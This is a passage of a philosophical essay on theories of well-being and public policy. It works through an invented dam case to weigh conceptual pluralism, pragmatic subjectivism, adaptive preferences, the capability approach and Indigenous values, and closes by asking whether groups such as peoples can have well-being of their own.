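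Critics ask why all these concepts count as concepts of *well-being*. Mitchell and Alexandrova think they share a thin core, something about how a person is doing or faring, which is too vague to determine whether a particular person is doing well. Fletcher and the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins think a thin core is not enough. Gavran Miloš reports that they take the passer-by and the friend to be looking at different aspects of a single thing, because otherwise "Masha is doing well" and "Masha is not doing well" would not conflict. Hawkins adds that when Masha tells a stranger in the street "I'm fine", she may mean only that she needs no help. Gavran Miloš is more worried that if each context supplies its own concept, we have no standard for saying that a local idea of the good life is inadequate or unjust.

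Östlund (2024), in *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities*, thinks Mitchell and Alexandrova understate how much they disagree with their critics. If well-being has aspects A, B and C, Fletcher can combine them into one complete standard. Conceptual pluralists allow that A and B may matter in one context, B and C in another, and C and D in a third, so two standards might have nothing in common. Östlund's example is a pleasant but addictive drug. One adviser recommends it because it feels good, and another would ban it to protect health. If they use different standards, they have not contradicted each other about what is good for people.

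Östlund replies that a shared subject does not require a shared definition. Hedonists and desire theorists disagree about what makes anything good for us, yet nobody accuses them of talking past each other, because both want to find the correct description. Conceptual pluralists also share an aim, which is to match concepts and standards to the contexts they suit. This answers the charge of confusion well, and it means that the townspeople and the 80 can have a real disagreement about which concept suits the decision.

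This is also where the view is least helpful to an official. The dam is both an energy project and the end of a people's river, and she has to make one decision about it. If her department classifies it as an energy project, the planner's concept will seem the obvious one to use. The economist Richard Layard has argued that without a single concept a government cannot claim to have "a coherent set of policies". Mitchell and Alexandrova reject this, and they are right that a hospital and a parks department can sensibly use different measures. But a government that accepts two concepts still needs some way to decide what to do when they lead to opposite conclusions about the same valley.

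### What people regard as good for them

Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend pragmatic subjectivism, which holds that officials should rely on people's own views of what is good for them instead of settling what well-being is.

Pragmatic subjectivism is not a desire theory, though the two are easy to confuse. A pragmatic subjectivist could believe that hedonism or Griffin's list is true and still think a government should not impose it. Similarly, a woman who thinks religion is a mistake might still drive her elderly neighbour to church, because it is the neighbour's life. The case for deferring to people's own values is stronger for a state than for a neighbour, because officials have more power, know less about the people affected, and act for citizens who will never agree on a theory.

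This view is concerned with a person's welfare values, the things she cares about as part of her own life going well, so it does not commit a government to serving every passing wish. If the 80 regard fishing on this river with their grandchildren as part of living well, its loss counts, even if it fits no heading on a philosopher's list. The cheaper power counts because the townspeople value it. The 20 members who want the dam count as gaining, whatever their elders think they ought to value. On the figures in the table, a government that simply added up these values would favour the dam by a margin of 120 and build it, whereas one that used the revised list above would refuse.

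But some of the most important losses may not be losses to anyone's personal welfare. An opponent might say that the river should run for its own sake, or for her ancestors, and be offended by the suggestion that she opposes the dam for her own benefit. If 30 of the 80 opponents speak this way and report no personal loss, the losses fall from 800 to 500 and the surplus rises from 120 to 420. The dam then looks better because some of its opponents object for reasons other than self-interest.

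A pragmatic subjectivist can reply that governments should care about more than well-being, and should weigh the river's own claims, or a treaty, separately. This is a reasonable reply and may suit someone who regards the river's good as separate from her own, but it works less well for someone who regards the river as a relative. An interviewer who asks her "Is this good for you, or for the river?" introduces a distinction she might not draw.

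Officials may also be unable to do without a theory. Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that attempts to stay neutral fail to be accounts of well-being, fail to guide policy, or rely on a theory after all. Pragmatic subjectivists can accept that they are not giving an account of well-being, but guiding policy is harder for them. The dam's beneficiaries and victims value different things, and asking them what they value does not show how much each loss should weigh. *Theories of well-being and well-being policy* argues that policymakers often need a specific theory to judge a policy's effects on welfare, and that they should say openly which one they are using.

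Hersch proposes that well-being consists of "endorsed veridical experiences", roughly, experiences that are true to reality and that the person approves of. Days on the real river would qualify, unlike days in Nozick's machine. But if an opponent dies before the valley floods, she never experiences the loss of the river, so on this proposal the loss could not make her life worse.

### Wants shaped by deprivation

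The most serious objection to relying on people's own values is that hardship can change those values. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Gavran Miloš recounts Martha Nussbaum's example of women who grow up in a society that expects them to go without schooling, do all the housework, and eat only after everyone else has finished, so that they often go hungry. Some of these women may not want an education, a job, or even enough to eat. If well-being were the satisfaction of desires, they would be doing well. Nussbaum's own list of capabilities is partly a response to this problem.

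The objection applies to pragmatic subjectivism even though it is not a desire theory. A government that promotes only what people regard as good for them will do little for people who have learnt to regard very little as good for them, and it will find less to remedy the worse their deprivation is and the longer it lasts. A list pluralist avoids this problem because she can say that food and education are good for these women whether or not they ask for them.

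One reply is that people usually care about more than they complain about. A woman who never asks for a larger meal may still care about being healthy and living to see her children grow up, and hunger threatens both. An official who asked her in private what she cared about, and gave her time to answer, would probably find reasons to act. Governments can also widen people's options without forcing anyone to take them. Opening a school to girls lets them find out whether they want an education, and some will find that they do.

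This reply covers many cases but not all. Some people may sincerely hold, after thinking about it, that they deserve less than others. A pragmatic subjectivist must either accept those values or count only values formed under decent conditions. The second option requires her to say which conditions are decent, and so to settle some of the questions about well-being she had left open. Adaptive preferences therefore do not defeat the view outright, but they show that it needs a minimum standard from outside people's current values. She can still point out that a mistake in the woman's judgement is no evidence that the official's is any better.

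There is some historical reason to worry about the official. The Aborigines Act that led to the removals from Broome made an official called the Chief Protector the legal guardian of Aboriginal children. Someone who already thinks of another people's way of life as a deprivation will see adaptation everywhere in it. They will mistake contentment with a small income for resignation, and attachment to a place for ignorance of other places. The people themselves will also find this diagnosis hard to answer, because it implies that the official should discount their testimony.

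Circumstances shape all values, so that cannot be enough reason to treat a value as a symptom. Kaitiakitanga developed as settlers adapted to Aotearoa, and nobody should call it a symptom for that reason. Circumstances also shaped the values of the townspeople, who grew up buying what they needed and moving for work. A Māori philosopher might wonder whether their indifference to the valley results from several generations without ties to land.

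Calling a value adapted in the troubling sense requires evidence that people lack a particular good, stopped wanting it (or never began to) because they could not have it, and would want it if it became available. The preferences of Nussbaum's hungry women plausibly meet this test, but much of mabu liyan does not. The Yawuru woman with a full-time job and the father who moved to Perth know what the alternatives are like and have kept their values, which most townspeople could not say of themselves.

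In the dam case, the test also picks out the grandchildren of the 80, if they grow up in town and no longer want the river. Their preference would be clearly adaptive, since the state would have taken the river away before they could learn to want it. A survey of their welfare values would record no loss. A critic of adaptive preferences who worries about women in traditional villages but not about assimilated grandchildren is applying the idea selectively.

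### Equals, or only in translation

Of these views, only conceptual pluralism treats Indigenous values as equal from the start. Under it, mabu liyan is a concept of well-being equal to the planner's or the philosopher's, and the Yawuru do not have to restate it in anyone else's terms. But equality between concepts does not by itself give the Yawuru an equal say over the valley.

The lists that list pluralists have published so far include these values only under other headings, so that a relationship with a river counts as a personal relation and guardianship counts as an accomplishment. List pluralism does not require this. If Indigenous thinkers had an equal part in writing the list, it could include their values in their own right, though every item would then count as good for the townspeople too.

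Under pragmatic subjectivism, what the river people value about their own lives counts in the same way as what the townspeople value about theirs. But each value has to belong to an individual and concern her own good, so values still have to be translated into those terms. Some of the 80 will find that easy, but others will have to describe the loss of a relative as a loss to themselves before the government can count it.

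## Whether the capability approach can include Indigenous values

The capability approach might spare the river people some of this translation. Its users judge how well someone is doing by what she is really free to do and be, so they need not start from her income or what she reports about her own welfare. The economist Amartya Sen first set it out in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", as Watene notes in her doctoral thesis. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has since extended it to disability, nationality and the treatment of other species. Indigenous scholars have used the approach and criticised it. *Indigenous peoples and the capability approach*, which introduces a special issue of a development journal, reports conclusions ranging from "severe limitations" to "helpful tools and insights".

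### Capabilities, functionings and conversion factors

Sen asked what a society that cares about equality should equalise. Klein (2015), in *A critical review of the capability approach in Australian Indigenous policy*, explains why Sen rejected the usual answers. Equal resources leave people unequal, because some can do much more with them than others. Measuring equality by satisfaction hides the deprivation of people who have got used to having little.

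Suppose a woman who lives by the ancestral river owns a small boat, which is a resource. Catching salmon and sharing them with her cousins are *functionings*, Sen's word for the things a person does and the states she is in. Her *capability* is her real freedom to achieve those functionings. Whether the boat gives her that freedom depends on *conversion factors*, which can be personal, such as her strength and what her grandmother taught her about the river; social, such as a permit rule; or environmental, such as the number of salmon that still swim upstream. After the dam goes up, she still has the boat, and perhaps more money, but she has lost the capability because there are no salmon to catch.

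Her brother has an identical boat but never takes it out. He has the capability without the functioning, and the dam would take that capability from him too. A capability measure could also record that the grandchildren who grow up in town and don't want the river were never free to fish there. The Yawuru survey covered both functionings and capabilities by asking what people had eaten and whether they felt able to go on country to hunt and fish.

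Klein adds that Sen counts a person's part in a decision as a freedom separate from the options she ends up with. If the state flooded the valley without asking anyone, the 80 opponents would lose both the river and their say in the decision. The 20 members who want the dam would get it, but they would have had no say either.

### Sen's open list and Nussbaum's ten capabilities

A capability measure records the loss of the river only if fishing there, or something like it, is among the capabilities that count. Sen declines to say which capabilities count. He thinks the people concerned should decide by public discussion, partly because societies differ and partly because taking part in the decision is itself valuable. Nussbaum names ten capabilities that she thinks every just society must secure for everyone up to a minimum level. They are life; health; bodily integrity; the use of one's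 senses, imagination and thought; the emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

Sen's and Nussbaum's versions of the capability approach both looked able to include Indigenous values. Under Sen's, a people can name speaking its language or looking after a fishing ground as a capability without fitting it under a philosopher's heading. Nussbaum's list has headings that sound close to such values. "Other species" means being able to live in relation to animals, plants and the natural world, and control over one's environment includes political control. A fixed list also offers some protection against a majority that doesn't care, and Nussbaum argues for one because public discussion may ignore people at the margins.

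That worry is serious in the dam case, where 900 of the 1,000 people in the discussion live in town. Klein makes a similar point about Australia, where settlers colonised Aboriginal people through the same democratic institutions that would host the discussion. But she also thinks Nussbaum's list risks paternalism. Practical reason, for example, has strong roots in Western philosophy and may crowd out other ways of thinking about a good life. She cites the anthropologist Jon Altman's warning that universal lists tend to favour what the mainstream already values, as when Australian governments reduce Indigenous well-being to a set of socio-economic indicators.

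People can also use an open list of capabilities in unexpected ways. Noel Pearson, an Aboriginal lawyer, and the Cape York Institute drew on Sen's book *Development as Freedom* to argue for welfare reform in the Cape York region of far north Queensland. A trial in four Indigenous communities attached conditions to welfare payments and controlled how some people spent them, with the aim of getting children into school and adults into work. Klein argues that this misreads Sen, because the reformers chose the capabilities in advance and treated coercion as an acceptable way to create them. A defender could answer that a child who misses school loses freedoms she will never know about, a point Sen would also recognise. Sen's framework doesn't settle this dispute by itself, because he leaves the ranking of capabilities to public discussion.

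### Watene's argument from kinship

Watene (2016), in *Valuing nature*, asks whether the approach can capture how Māori philosophy values the natural world. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Sen values nature in light of human agency.
2. Nussbaum values nature in light of dignity.
3. Māori values express a kinship with nature that rests on whakapapa, or genealogy, in both its physical and its spiritual dimensions.
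4. Therefore, current versions of the approach encourage and even require a conversation with Māori, but they have no room for everything Māori would bring to it.

The argument is about current versions of the capability approach, so it leaves open whether a better version is possible. It requires only that Māori value a river in a way that neither agency nor dignity explains, not that the river itself has well-being.

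Sen treats freedom as both the main goal and the main means of development, which supports the premise. But his idea of agency is wider than self-interest. Klein quotes him describing it as the freedom to act "in pursuit of whatever goals or values he or she regards as important". An opponent of the dam may want the river to run for its own sake, and if the state prevents her from protecting it, Sen can count that as a loss of agency. He can therefore include the 30 opponents who speak only for the river and report no loss to themselves. A survey of personal welfare would leave them out.

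Still, Sen's account includes the river only because somebody values it. If the whole people died out or lost interest, his framework would give no reason to keep the river flowing. On the Māori account, the river is an ancestor and remains one even if its descendants forget it. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form than it first seems to have. Sen can include any goal people have, but not value that doesn't depend on people.

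Nussbaum thinks animals have a claim to the capabilities they need for a life worthy of their dignity, but she makes no such claim for rivers. Her "other species" capability protects a person's relationship with nature as part of that person's life, so a river benefits only indirectly. Some critics want to extend capabilities to whole ecosystems, arguing that no animal can flourish without its habitat.

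Such an extension would meet only part of Watene's objection. If rivers have dignity, presumably they all have it equally, and that does not explain a Māori woman's particular duties to the river she descends from. Whakapapa eventually connects her to everything too, but it records how distant each connection is, so it can explain why she owes more to one river than to another.

**Māori values and kinship.** This premise is well supported as a description of Māori philosophy, since in whakapapa, as Watene describes it, rivers are among a person's relatives. Watene asks whether the capability approach can capture the way Māori value rivers, so her argument doesn't depend on convincing the townspeople, who may doubt that a river can be anybody's ancestor.

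The doubters can reply that if the task is only to capture how people value something, "being able to live as a descendant of this river" could be listed as a capability. That would improve on a count of fish, because it covers the woman's side of the relationship, including the duties she wants to be free to carry out. But it leaves out the river's side. If a factory secretly poisoned the river and she went on caring for it without knowing, her freedom to live as its descendant might look undamaged for years while the river, her relative, was dying.

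If, as Watene holds, living well mostly means relating well, an assessment of people's lives has to cover the river, because nobody can judge how a relationship is going by looking at only one of its members. This is true even if a government protects the river separately, for instance under a treaty.

The obstacle in both Sen and Nussbaum is normative individualism, the view that only individuals ultimately matter morally. Leßmann and Roche (2013), in *Collectivity in the Capability Approach*, point out that the approach is not individualistic in every sense, since it accounts for how much society influences a person. But it keeps what Nussbaum calls the principle of each person as an end. Anyone replying to Watene must decide whether to keep this principle, and the three main replies differ on this point.

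### Self-determination as a collective capability

The political scientist Michael Murphy would add self-determination as a capability. Murphy (2014), in *Self-Determination and Indigenous Health*, describes it as a freedom that only the members of a distinct political community can realise, by working together within shared institutions. It includes deciding who belongs to the community, setting up institutions that reflect its language and culture and, above all, making decisions that reflect the community's own priorities without outside interference or domination. Murphy thinks individual freedom depends on self-determination, because a person has little meaningful control over the decisions that govern her life if an outside authority imposed the political system in which she votes.

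In the dam case, suppose the state gives each of the 100 members a vote in a regional assembly of 1,000. Each member gains an individual political freedom, but the townspeople can still outvote them nine to one on everything that concerns the river. Murphy can say that the members still lack collective self-determination. His proposal also improves on Nussbaum's list. He notes that she includes only individual property rights under control over one's environment, so her list would not cover land that a people holds together.

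Sen rejects the idea of collective capabilities, apart from a few that belong to humanity as a whole. According to an essay by the development scholar Solava Ibrahim in Leßmann and Roche's collection, Sen prefers the term "socially dependent individual capabilities". He could say that each of the 100 has lost her own freedom to govern the valley *with these other people*. This describes the loss almost as well as Murphy's account does, so the argument for self-determination doesn't depend on calling the lost capability "collective".

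Sabina Alkire, another capability scholar, raises a different objection. She points out that talk of a group's capability assumes that every member values it. Twenty members of the river people, for example, may care more about cheap power than about who governs the valley. Ibrahim responds by requiring that members take part voluntarily, that the group not deliberately exclude anyone from the benefits, and that personal rights remain in place. Under these conditions, a capability can be collective even if it is not equally good for everyone.

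Murphy argues that self-determination is valuable in itself and also leads to other goods, including better health. Much of his evidence is indirect. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot, who first studied workplaces and later other parts of life, found that people who feel in control of their lives tend to be healthier. In the most relevant study, Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared Indigenous communities in British Columbia. Youth suicide was low or absent in communities that had secured some self-government and control of local services, and were defending their land rights and reviving their culture. It was far higher in those that had made little progress on these things.

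This pattern is striking but hard to interpret. Chandler and Lalonde stress the continuity of culture, while other researchers credit community control. Communities with fewer troubles to begin with may also find it easier to win self-government. Murphy mentions a similar initiative in Northern Ontario that did not reduce suicide as people had hoped, and he admits that systematic studies of self-determination and Indigenous health were "virtually non-existent" when he wrote. The case for self-determination as part of a good life is stronger than the case for it as a health measure. Seeing it as part of a good life also fits its place in mabu liyan, according to Yap and Yu.

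Murphy's answer to Watene is practical. A people that governs its own valley can treat the river as an ancestor without persuading a capability theorist that it is one. But his theory still values self-determination largely for its benefits to the people who have it. If a majority of them voted to dam the river, they would have fully exercised their capability for self-determination, and Murphy's account would give no grounds for objecting on the river's behalf.

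### Functionings for a river

A proposal published in 2020 applies the capability approach to the Whanganui River in New Zealand. The country made the river a legal person in 2017 and appointed two guardians to promote its health and well-being, but the law does not define a river's well-being. The proposal describes it as a set of functionings, such as being clean, flowing unhindered and being respected as an ancestor. A capability is the freedom to achieve a functioning, such as a person's freedom to be healthy. The proposal gives the river functionings but no capabilities, because a river makes no choices.

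To accommodate this, the proposal replaces normative individualism with "ethical ancestorialism", under which everyone and everything that is an ancestor, or may become one, counts morally. Individualism would still govern how people treat one another. When their actions affect nature, people would also have to weigh the river's well-being, which would sometimes outweigh their own.

The proposal sorts the river's functionings into two lists:

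| | Examples | When people may interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Basic functionings | Freedom from irreversible pollution; flowing unhindered by dams and rerouting; being respected as an ancestor | Only if human survival depends on it |
| Non-basic functionings | Freedom from reversible pollution, agricultural use and commercial fishing | For substantial interests, if they repair the harm |

Two duties correspond to the lists. People must not harm the river irreversibly unless they need to do so to survive. They must also protect it from harm generally, because they have received so much from it and owe something in return. Fishermen who wanted new machinery would therefore have to show the guardians how it would affect the river. The guardians would have to forbid machinery that caused lasting damage, but they might allow machinery that caused repairable damage if the fishermen cleaned up afterwards.

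The invented dam fails under these rules because it blocks the river and nobody needs cheaper power to survive. The surplus of 120 makes no difference, and neither would a surplus of 120,000. An opponent of the dam no longer has to present the harm to the river as a harm to herself. Of the three replies, this one comes closest to what Watene asks for.

It also gives up the most of the capability approach. Once a river counts as an end in itself, the principle of each person as an end no longer limits moral concern to people. Freedom, which is central to Sen's version, plays no role in the river's well-being. A critic could say that only a measure of ecological health remains, expressed in capability language. That is a little unfair, because the lists usefully separate damage that people can repair from damage they can't, and because "being respected as an ancestor" is not an ordinary ecological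 indicator. This functioning depends on what people think and do, which may seem odd, but so does being respected as a person.

The proposal is harder to justify to people who don't share the Māori understanding of rivers, because it assumes that understanding without arguing for it. The assumption is reasonable in New Zealand, where the law already recognises that understanding and the lists would become binding only with the consent of both the Whanganui tribe and the government. But the townspeople in the dam case have given no such consent. Some will want to know why they should pay more for electricity because other people regard the river as an ancestor, and the proposal gives them no reason they would accept.

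### Whether an open list needs repair

The remaining reply is that Sen's version needs no change. Yap and Yu treat his refusal to prescribe a list as an invitation to build measures from Indigenous ideas. In their view, the result depends on why people are measuring well-being, how they conceive of it, how they choose the measures and who makes the choice. Nothing in Sen's framework stops the Yawuru from answering all four questions for themselves. As Murphy notes, Sen accepts partial or tentative lists provided that local democratic discussion can change them. Someone who takes this view would tell Watene that Sen leaves the list open, so Māori can include kinship in it.

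If communities can choose what goes on the list of capabilities, the list can include many Indigenous values. It can include good relations as part of a good life, and not just as useful for it, as well as fishing with one's grandchildren and carrying out one's duties as a guardian. But each entry must be something that a person can do or be, which allows "keeping up my relationship with the river" but excludes "the river's own flourishing". Leaving the list this way gives the river no place independent of people. It also gives up Nussbaum's guarantee, since a government may leave off any value that a community may add.

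How much this matters depends on who fills in the list in practice. In 2025, Chaparro Rojas, De La Cruz and colleagues reviewed research that applied the capability approach to Indigenous peoples in *Exploring the application of the capability approach to the health and well-being*. They searched in four languages and found 20 sources covering 37 Indigenous groups, mostly in the global South. They also graded how far each community had taken part in the research.

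| Level of participation | What it means | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Professionals tell people what their problems are and what help they need | 2 |
| Consultation | Professionals ask for people's views, for example by questionnaire | 8 |
| Inclusion | Professionals seek a dialogue with some members of the community | 5 |
| Shared decision-making | Professionals and community negotiate, and the community has a formal right to be heard | 3 |
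| Decision-making authority | The community decides all major aspects of the work | 2 |

The review's text names only four sources at the level of inclusion, but its table lists five, for a total of 20. Either way, about half of the sources are at the two lowest levels. Communities had decision-making authority only in the Yawuru project and in a study with the Ninilchik Village Tribe in Alaska, where one participant said of the elders who notice falling numbers of clams and fish, "They're the memory in the room". Sen's idea that people should choose the capabilities that matter to them is therefore more common in the theory than in the research that cites it.

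Even so, researchers clearly prefer Sen. Chaparro Rojas and colleagues list 15 sources that follow him and two that follow Nussbaum, with one source in both groups. Some researchers who chose Sen's version for its flexibility found that it paid too little attention to collective capabilities, or that it could not capture Indigenous peoples' history of struggle and the unequal power they face. A study of the Aymara in Bolivia questioned whether his idea of freedom suits communities that put collective values before personal aspirations.

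These findings call for some caution. Chaparro Rojas and colleagues had little information to grade participation with, and they accept that such varied studies are hard to compare. Their regional figures add up to 39 groups, not 37. For Rwanda, they seem to count the Hutu and Tutsi as well as the Twa, which is generous under any definition of Indigenous peoples that requires them not to be dominant. Because they searched for work on health and well-being, they may have missed philosophical writing. None of the sources comes from New Zealand, so the review doesn't directly test Watene's argument about Māori values.

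One of the studies it covers does bear on the choice between these replies. Researchers in India used a women's capability index and Nussbaum's list to study 194 Indigenous women whom the government had moved out of wildlife sanctuaries into "rehabilitation colonies". The women said they now had better schools, health care and access to markets, but no forest and no good farmland. They also reported more drinking and domestic violence. The index included access to forest and farmland, so it could measure these losses as well as the gains, and in that respect a list of individual capabilities worked well.

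But the women had lost the forest because the state was protecting nature. If officials grant a forest or river a claim of its own but keep the power to interpret that claim, they can use it to remove the people who regard the place as kin. The 2020 proposal guards against this by drawing its lists from Māori knowledge and requiring the tribe's consent. Without something like the self-determination Murphy describes, the government would also define a river's well-being.

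## Whether a group can have well-being of its own

The table for the dam case has rows for individuals but none for the people to which 100 of them belong. An elder who tells a public inquiry that "our people would be worse off" may be saying that the table should have one, or she may be describing losses that it already includes. She could mean that the members as a whole would lose more than they gain. She could mean that they would lose something they can have only together, such as a language or a yearly gathering at the river. Or she could mean that the people itself would be worse off, beyond anything that happens to its members.

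### Losses in sum and losses in common

In the table, the members' gains and losses add up to −780. But a total or an average can hide how most people are doing. *What Is Group Well-Being?* (Wiland 2022) discusses an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley in which 99 people are unhappy and the hundredth, George, is so well off that the group's average beats that of 100 moderately happy people. Similarly, among the river people, if one of the 20 won the construction contract and gained 800 instead of 1, the members' total would rise to +19, and an official could report that the people had benefited. The elder presumably means a loss that one man's contract could not make up for.

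One candidate for a group's own well-being is what the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor calls irreducibly social goods. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, contrasts them with fresh air and national defence. Nobody can provide either to one resident without also providing it to her neighbour, but its value still consists of separate benefits to each. Taylor thinks language is different, because a speaker can be understood only if a system of meanings already exists, and no collection of individual remarks adds up to that system. He argues that culture supports action as language supports speech, so anyone who values people's ability to act has a reason to value culture. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, quotes his conclusion that cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

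This argument shows at most that people need some language and culture, and the grandchildren of the 80 would have both in town. To explain why losing *this* language is a loss even to someone who speaks another fluently, Taylor's defenders must also claim that nothing can replace her relation to it.

Taylor does not regard communities as persons, according to Keba, so he needs a kind of good that is neither a set of individual benefits nor a benefit to the group. Preda, in *Group rights and shared interests*, doubts that such a good is possible. A convivial party is a standard example of a good that nobody can enjoy alone. If the enjoyment belongs to the party as a whole, something other than the guests must be enjoying it, which makes the group a separate subject. If each guest enjoys the party, the enjoyment is individual, however much it depends on everyone else's. Some people compare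 a shared interest to an orchestra, which produces something that no player could produce alone. Preda replies that the members of an orchestra play different parts, whereas people who share an interest are more like an orchestra playing a single note, where more players only make it louder.

Preda, writing about rights, concludes that a genuine group right has to rest on an interest of the group itself. The elder can accept that the loss belongs to individuals without giving up much. Each of the 80 people would then lose a good of her own, but one that exists only while the others keep it up. This still differs from losing a boat, because an official can replace 80 boats one at a time but can't restore a gathering to one person without restoring it to the rest.

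### The case for group well-being

In *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, Takahashi (2026) defends the bolder claim that some groups can themselves fare well or badly. The paper is about organised groups such as firms, charities and states, which have an internal structure and some way of making decisions. Its main argument is that most of the usual theories of well-being apply to these groups without modification.

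A simple desire theory applies to any group that has desires. A charity can aim to reduce poverty by investing in farming, even if some of its staff would prefer another aim. Many philosophers think a desire is defined by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system consists of, which would allow a group's aims to count as desires. Objective list theories can also apply to groups. Fletcher's list, for example, includes achievement and virtue, and groups can certainly achieve things and are perhaps sometimes virtuous. It is a little odd that the list has items that apply to a company but none that apply to a river. Hedonism is harder to apply, because groups presumably feel nothing. But some hedonists identify pleasure with the attitude of being pleased about something, and a group that can have desires can perhaps have this attitude too.

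Takahashi also imagines a company that raises wages and dividends for no good reason. Every employee and shareholder gains, but the company loses assets, and it seems natural to call this bad for the company. If so, a company's well-being can fall while that of all its members rises. A sceptic can answer that "bad for the company" means only that the company will work less well, just as we can say that rust is bad for a car without implying that the car has well-being.

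### Whether well-being requires consciousness

Most philosophers of well-being think that only something capable of consciousness can have well-being. Lovett and Riedener argue on this basis that organisations have no well-being. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, quotes a related argument by Kendy Hess, who thinks people have rights because they are vulnerable to experiences such as hunger and humiliation, which groups cannot have. In the dam case, each of the 80 can grieve for the river, but on this view the people as a group has no grief of its own.

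Takahashi accepts for the sake of argument that groups are not conscious, but replies that the requirement is too strict. One reply uses the imaginary case of Daisy, who is awake and can talk but has lost all capacity for pleasure, pain and desire in an accident. Even a hedonist should say that her well-being is zero, not that she has none, since she is plainly worse off than she used to be. So something can have a level of well-being even if that level can never rise above or fall below zero, and groups might be like this even if hedonism is true. But this would not help the elder, because the dam cannot lower her people's well-being if it can only ever be zero.

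The more important reply concerns Ian, who lives to 75 but spends two periods of 30 years in a vegetative state and is healthy and conscious for only the other 15. We can say that his life as a whole went badly for him, although he lacked the capacity for consciousness during four-fifths of it. Takahashi infers that a whole may have well-being because some of its parts do, and proposes the weaker requirement that a thing can have well-being only if it is capable of consciousness or has a part that has well-being. This requirement rules out chairs but not groups of people.

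Ian's case may show only that a subject has to be conscious at some time. Takahashi anticipates this response and asks why being conscious at some times should entitle us to speak of Ian's well-being over his whole life. A fair answer is that the man who wakes up is the same man who lost 30 years. Ian's conscious periods all belong to him, but the river people's experiences belong to 100 different individuals. The step from parts of a life to members of a group is the weakest in the argument. Takahashi defends this step as modest because it only loosens a necessary condition, and meeting that condition does not prove that a thing has well-being. An ecosystem with sentient animals in it might meet it too, and the paper does not conclude that ecosystems have well-being.

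The positive case therefore depends on groups having desires and achievements of the kind that make a life go well. Collins, writing about blame, gives a reason to doubt this. She points out that complex machines also meet the usual functional tests for agency, and it is far from obvious that a machine fares badly when it misses a target. She thinks groups acquire something like sentience from their members, and that this gives them a limited range of moral rights, which depend on what human beings feel and do. If something similar is true of well-being, a people has the best claim to it while its members still care about their people.

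### What would be good for a group

If some groups have well-being, we still need to know what it consists in. Wiland distinguishes four views of how a group's well-being relates to that of its members. He does not defend a single theory, and he thinks different views may be right for different groups.

| View | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminative | The group has no well-being | People waiting for a shop to open |
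| Reductive | The group's well-being is a mathematical function of its members' | A population in a happiness survey |
| Partial | The group's well-being depends partly on its members' and partly on other things, such as success in its mission | A university department |
| Independent | The group's well-being depends only on other things | A company that does well by making profits |

A member's well-being might also depend on the group's. Wiland uses the example of a cross-country race in which only the five fastest runners on each team affect the result. The sixth runners from Arkansas and a rival team finish in the same time. Both want Arkansas to win, and equally strongly, because the rival runner grew up supporting Arkansas. Arkansas wins. The two runners have the same wishes, feelings and individual achievements, but Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner is better off simply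 because her team is.

Haybron, one of the pragmatic subjectivists, holds that a person's well-being must not depend on what other individuals or groups are like, since it would then be alien to her. Wiland answers that a group she calls "we" is not alien to her. Someone who introduces herself by naming her river and her ancestors would probably find that obvious. Wiland thinks that the well-being of a group and the well-being of its members most likely depend on each other when the group exists to look after its members and they identify with it, as in a family or a trade union. A people is more like these groups than like a company.

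Patterson (2025) gives a more definite account in *The Good Life & Group Agents*, a doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University. He argues that a group agent's well-being need not equal any simple function of its members' well-being. It involves the group's capacity to realise its "narrative self-identity" through autonomous action, which roughly means living out its own story of who it is by acting on its own decisions. This could explain how moving the river people to town might harm them as a people even if every member's income rose. It would also make self-determination part of the people's own good, whereas Murphy values it mainly for what it does for the members.

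### Peoples, language communities and lineages

These arguments apply best to firms and universities. Takahashi takes no position on unorganised groups. Patterson limits his account to group agents made up only of persons, and Wiland sets aside even a household that counts its dog as a member.

A people with a council and rules of membership may be organised enough to have well-being of its own. The Yawuru corporation that holds native title is certainly organised enough, but it is not the Yawuru people. It could grow rich from leasing land while the language died out, and if a court dissolved it, the people would still exist. An official would therefore be seriously mistaken to treat the corporation's success as the people's good. Making organisation a condition of well-being is also perverse, because a state that destroyed a people's institutions could then claim that the people no longer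 had any well-being to damage. A defender of the condition can call the destruction a harm, but she cannot say that the people fared badly for the next 50 years.

Language communities are often even less organised. Preda mentions Irish, which many people in Ireland can speak, although most of them use English every day. Irish speakers have no common procedure for making decisions, so it is hard to find an aim they hold as a group, beyond each person's hope that the language will survive. Wiland doubts that organisation matters so much. He suggests that even the chess players in New York's Washington Square Park may have a group well-being fairly independent of their individual well-being, but he does not explain what it would consist of. It seems simpler to say that if Irish died out, each speaker would lose a good they all share.

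A lineage is a harder case, because its dead and unborn members cannot take part in any decision. Still, parts of the theory fit it. Many of its members have or had well-being, so it passes the weaker consciousness test, and Ian's example already treats something spread over time as a whole. On Watene's account, each generation inherits its ancestors' hopes, which gives a lineage something like continuing aims. Whakapapa places a person in a story that began long before her, much as Patterson's narrative identity requires. But whakapapa also includes rivers, animals and plants. A theorist could make the lineage fit by leaving these relatives out, but then the river people would again have to describe their values in somebody else's terms.

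### How much normative individualism can keep

Many liberals hope to take a people's losses seriously without deciding whether the people is itself a subject of well-being. They can remain normative individualists, who hold that only individual persons are, in the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's words, "the units of ultimate moral concern". Lyon (2022) points out in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?* that this view does not require explaining a society by studying its members one at a time.

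Normative individualism also puts few limits on what a government may protect. In *Critiques and Debates*, Robeyns (2017) objects to calling the environment a capability, because it is a precondition for having capabilities, but adds that a necessary precondition with no substitute may matter more than some capabilities. A normative individualist could likewise protect a river or a language as an irreplaceable condition of the lives that the 80 want to lead.

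Lyon goes further and argues that officials may treat groups as units of concern in their evaluations even if only individuals matter in the end. A policy that changes a group's position will affect members who are not yet born, and nobody can list them. In the dam case, this would justify adding a row to the table for the river people as a group, to represent the descendants who are missing from it.

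A normative individualist can therefore count the loss of the people's language, its gatherings, its power to govern the valley, and the chance to pass all of these on, because the members share these losses. Together they may be enough to justify stopping the dam. If the table had left out a shared good worth more than 1.2 to each of the 100 members, including it would cancel the surplus of 120 without treating the group as a subject with well-being of its own.

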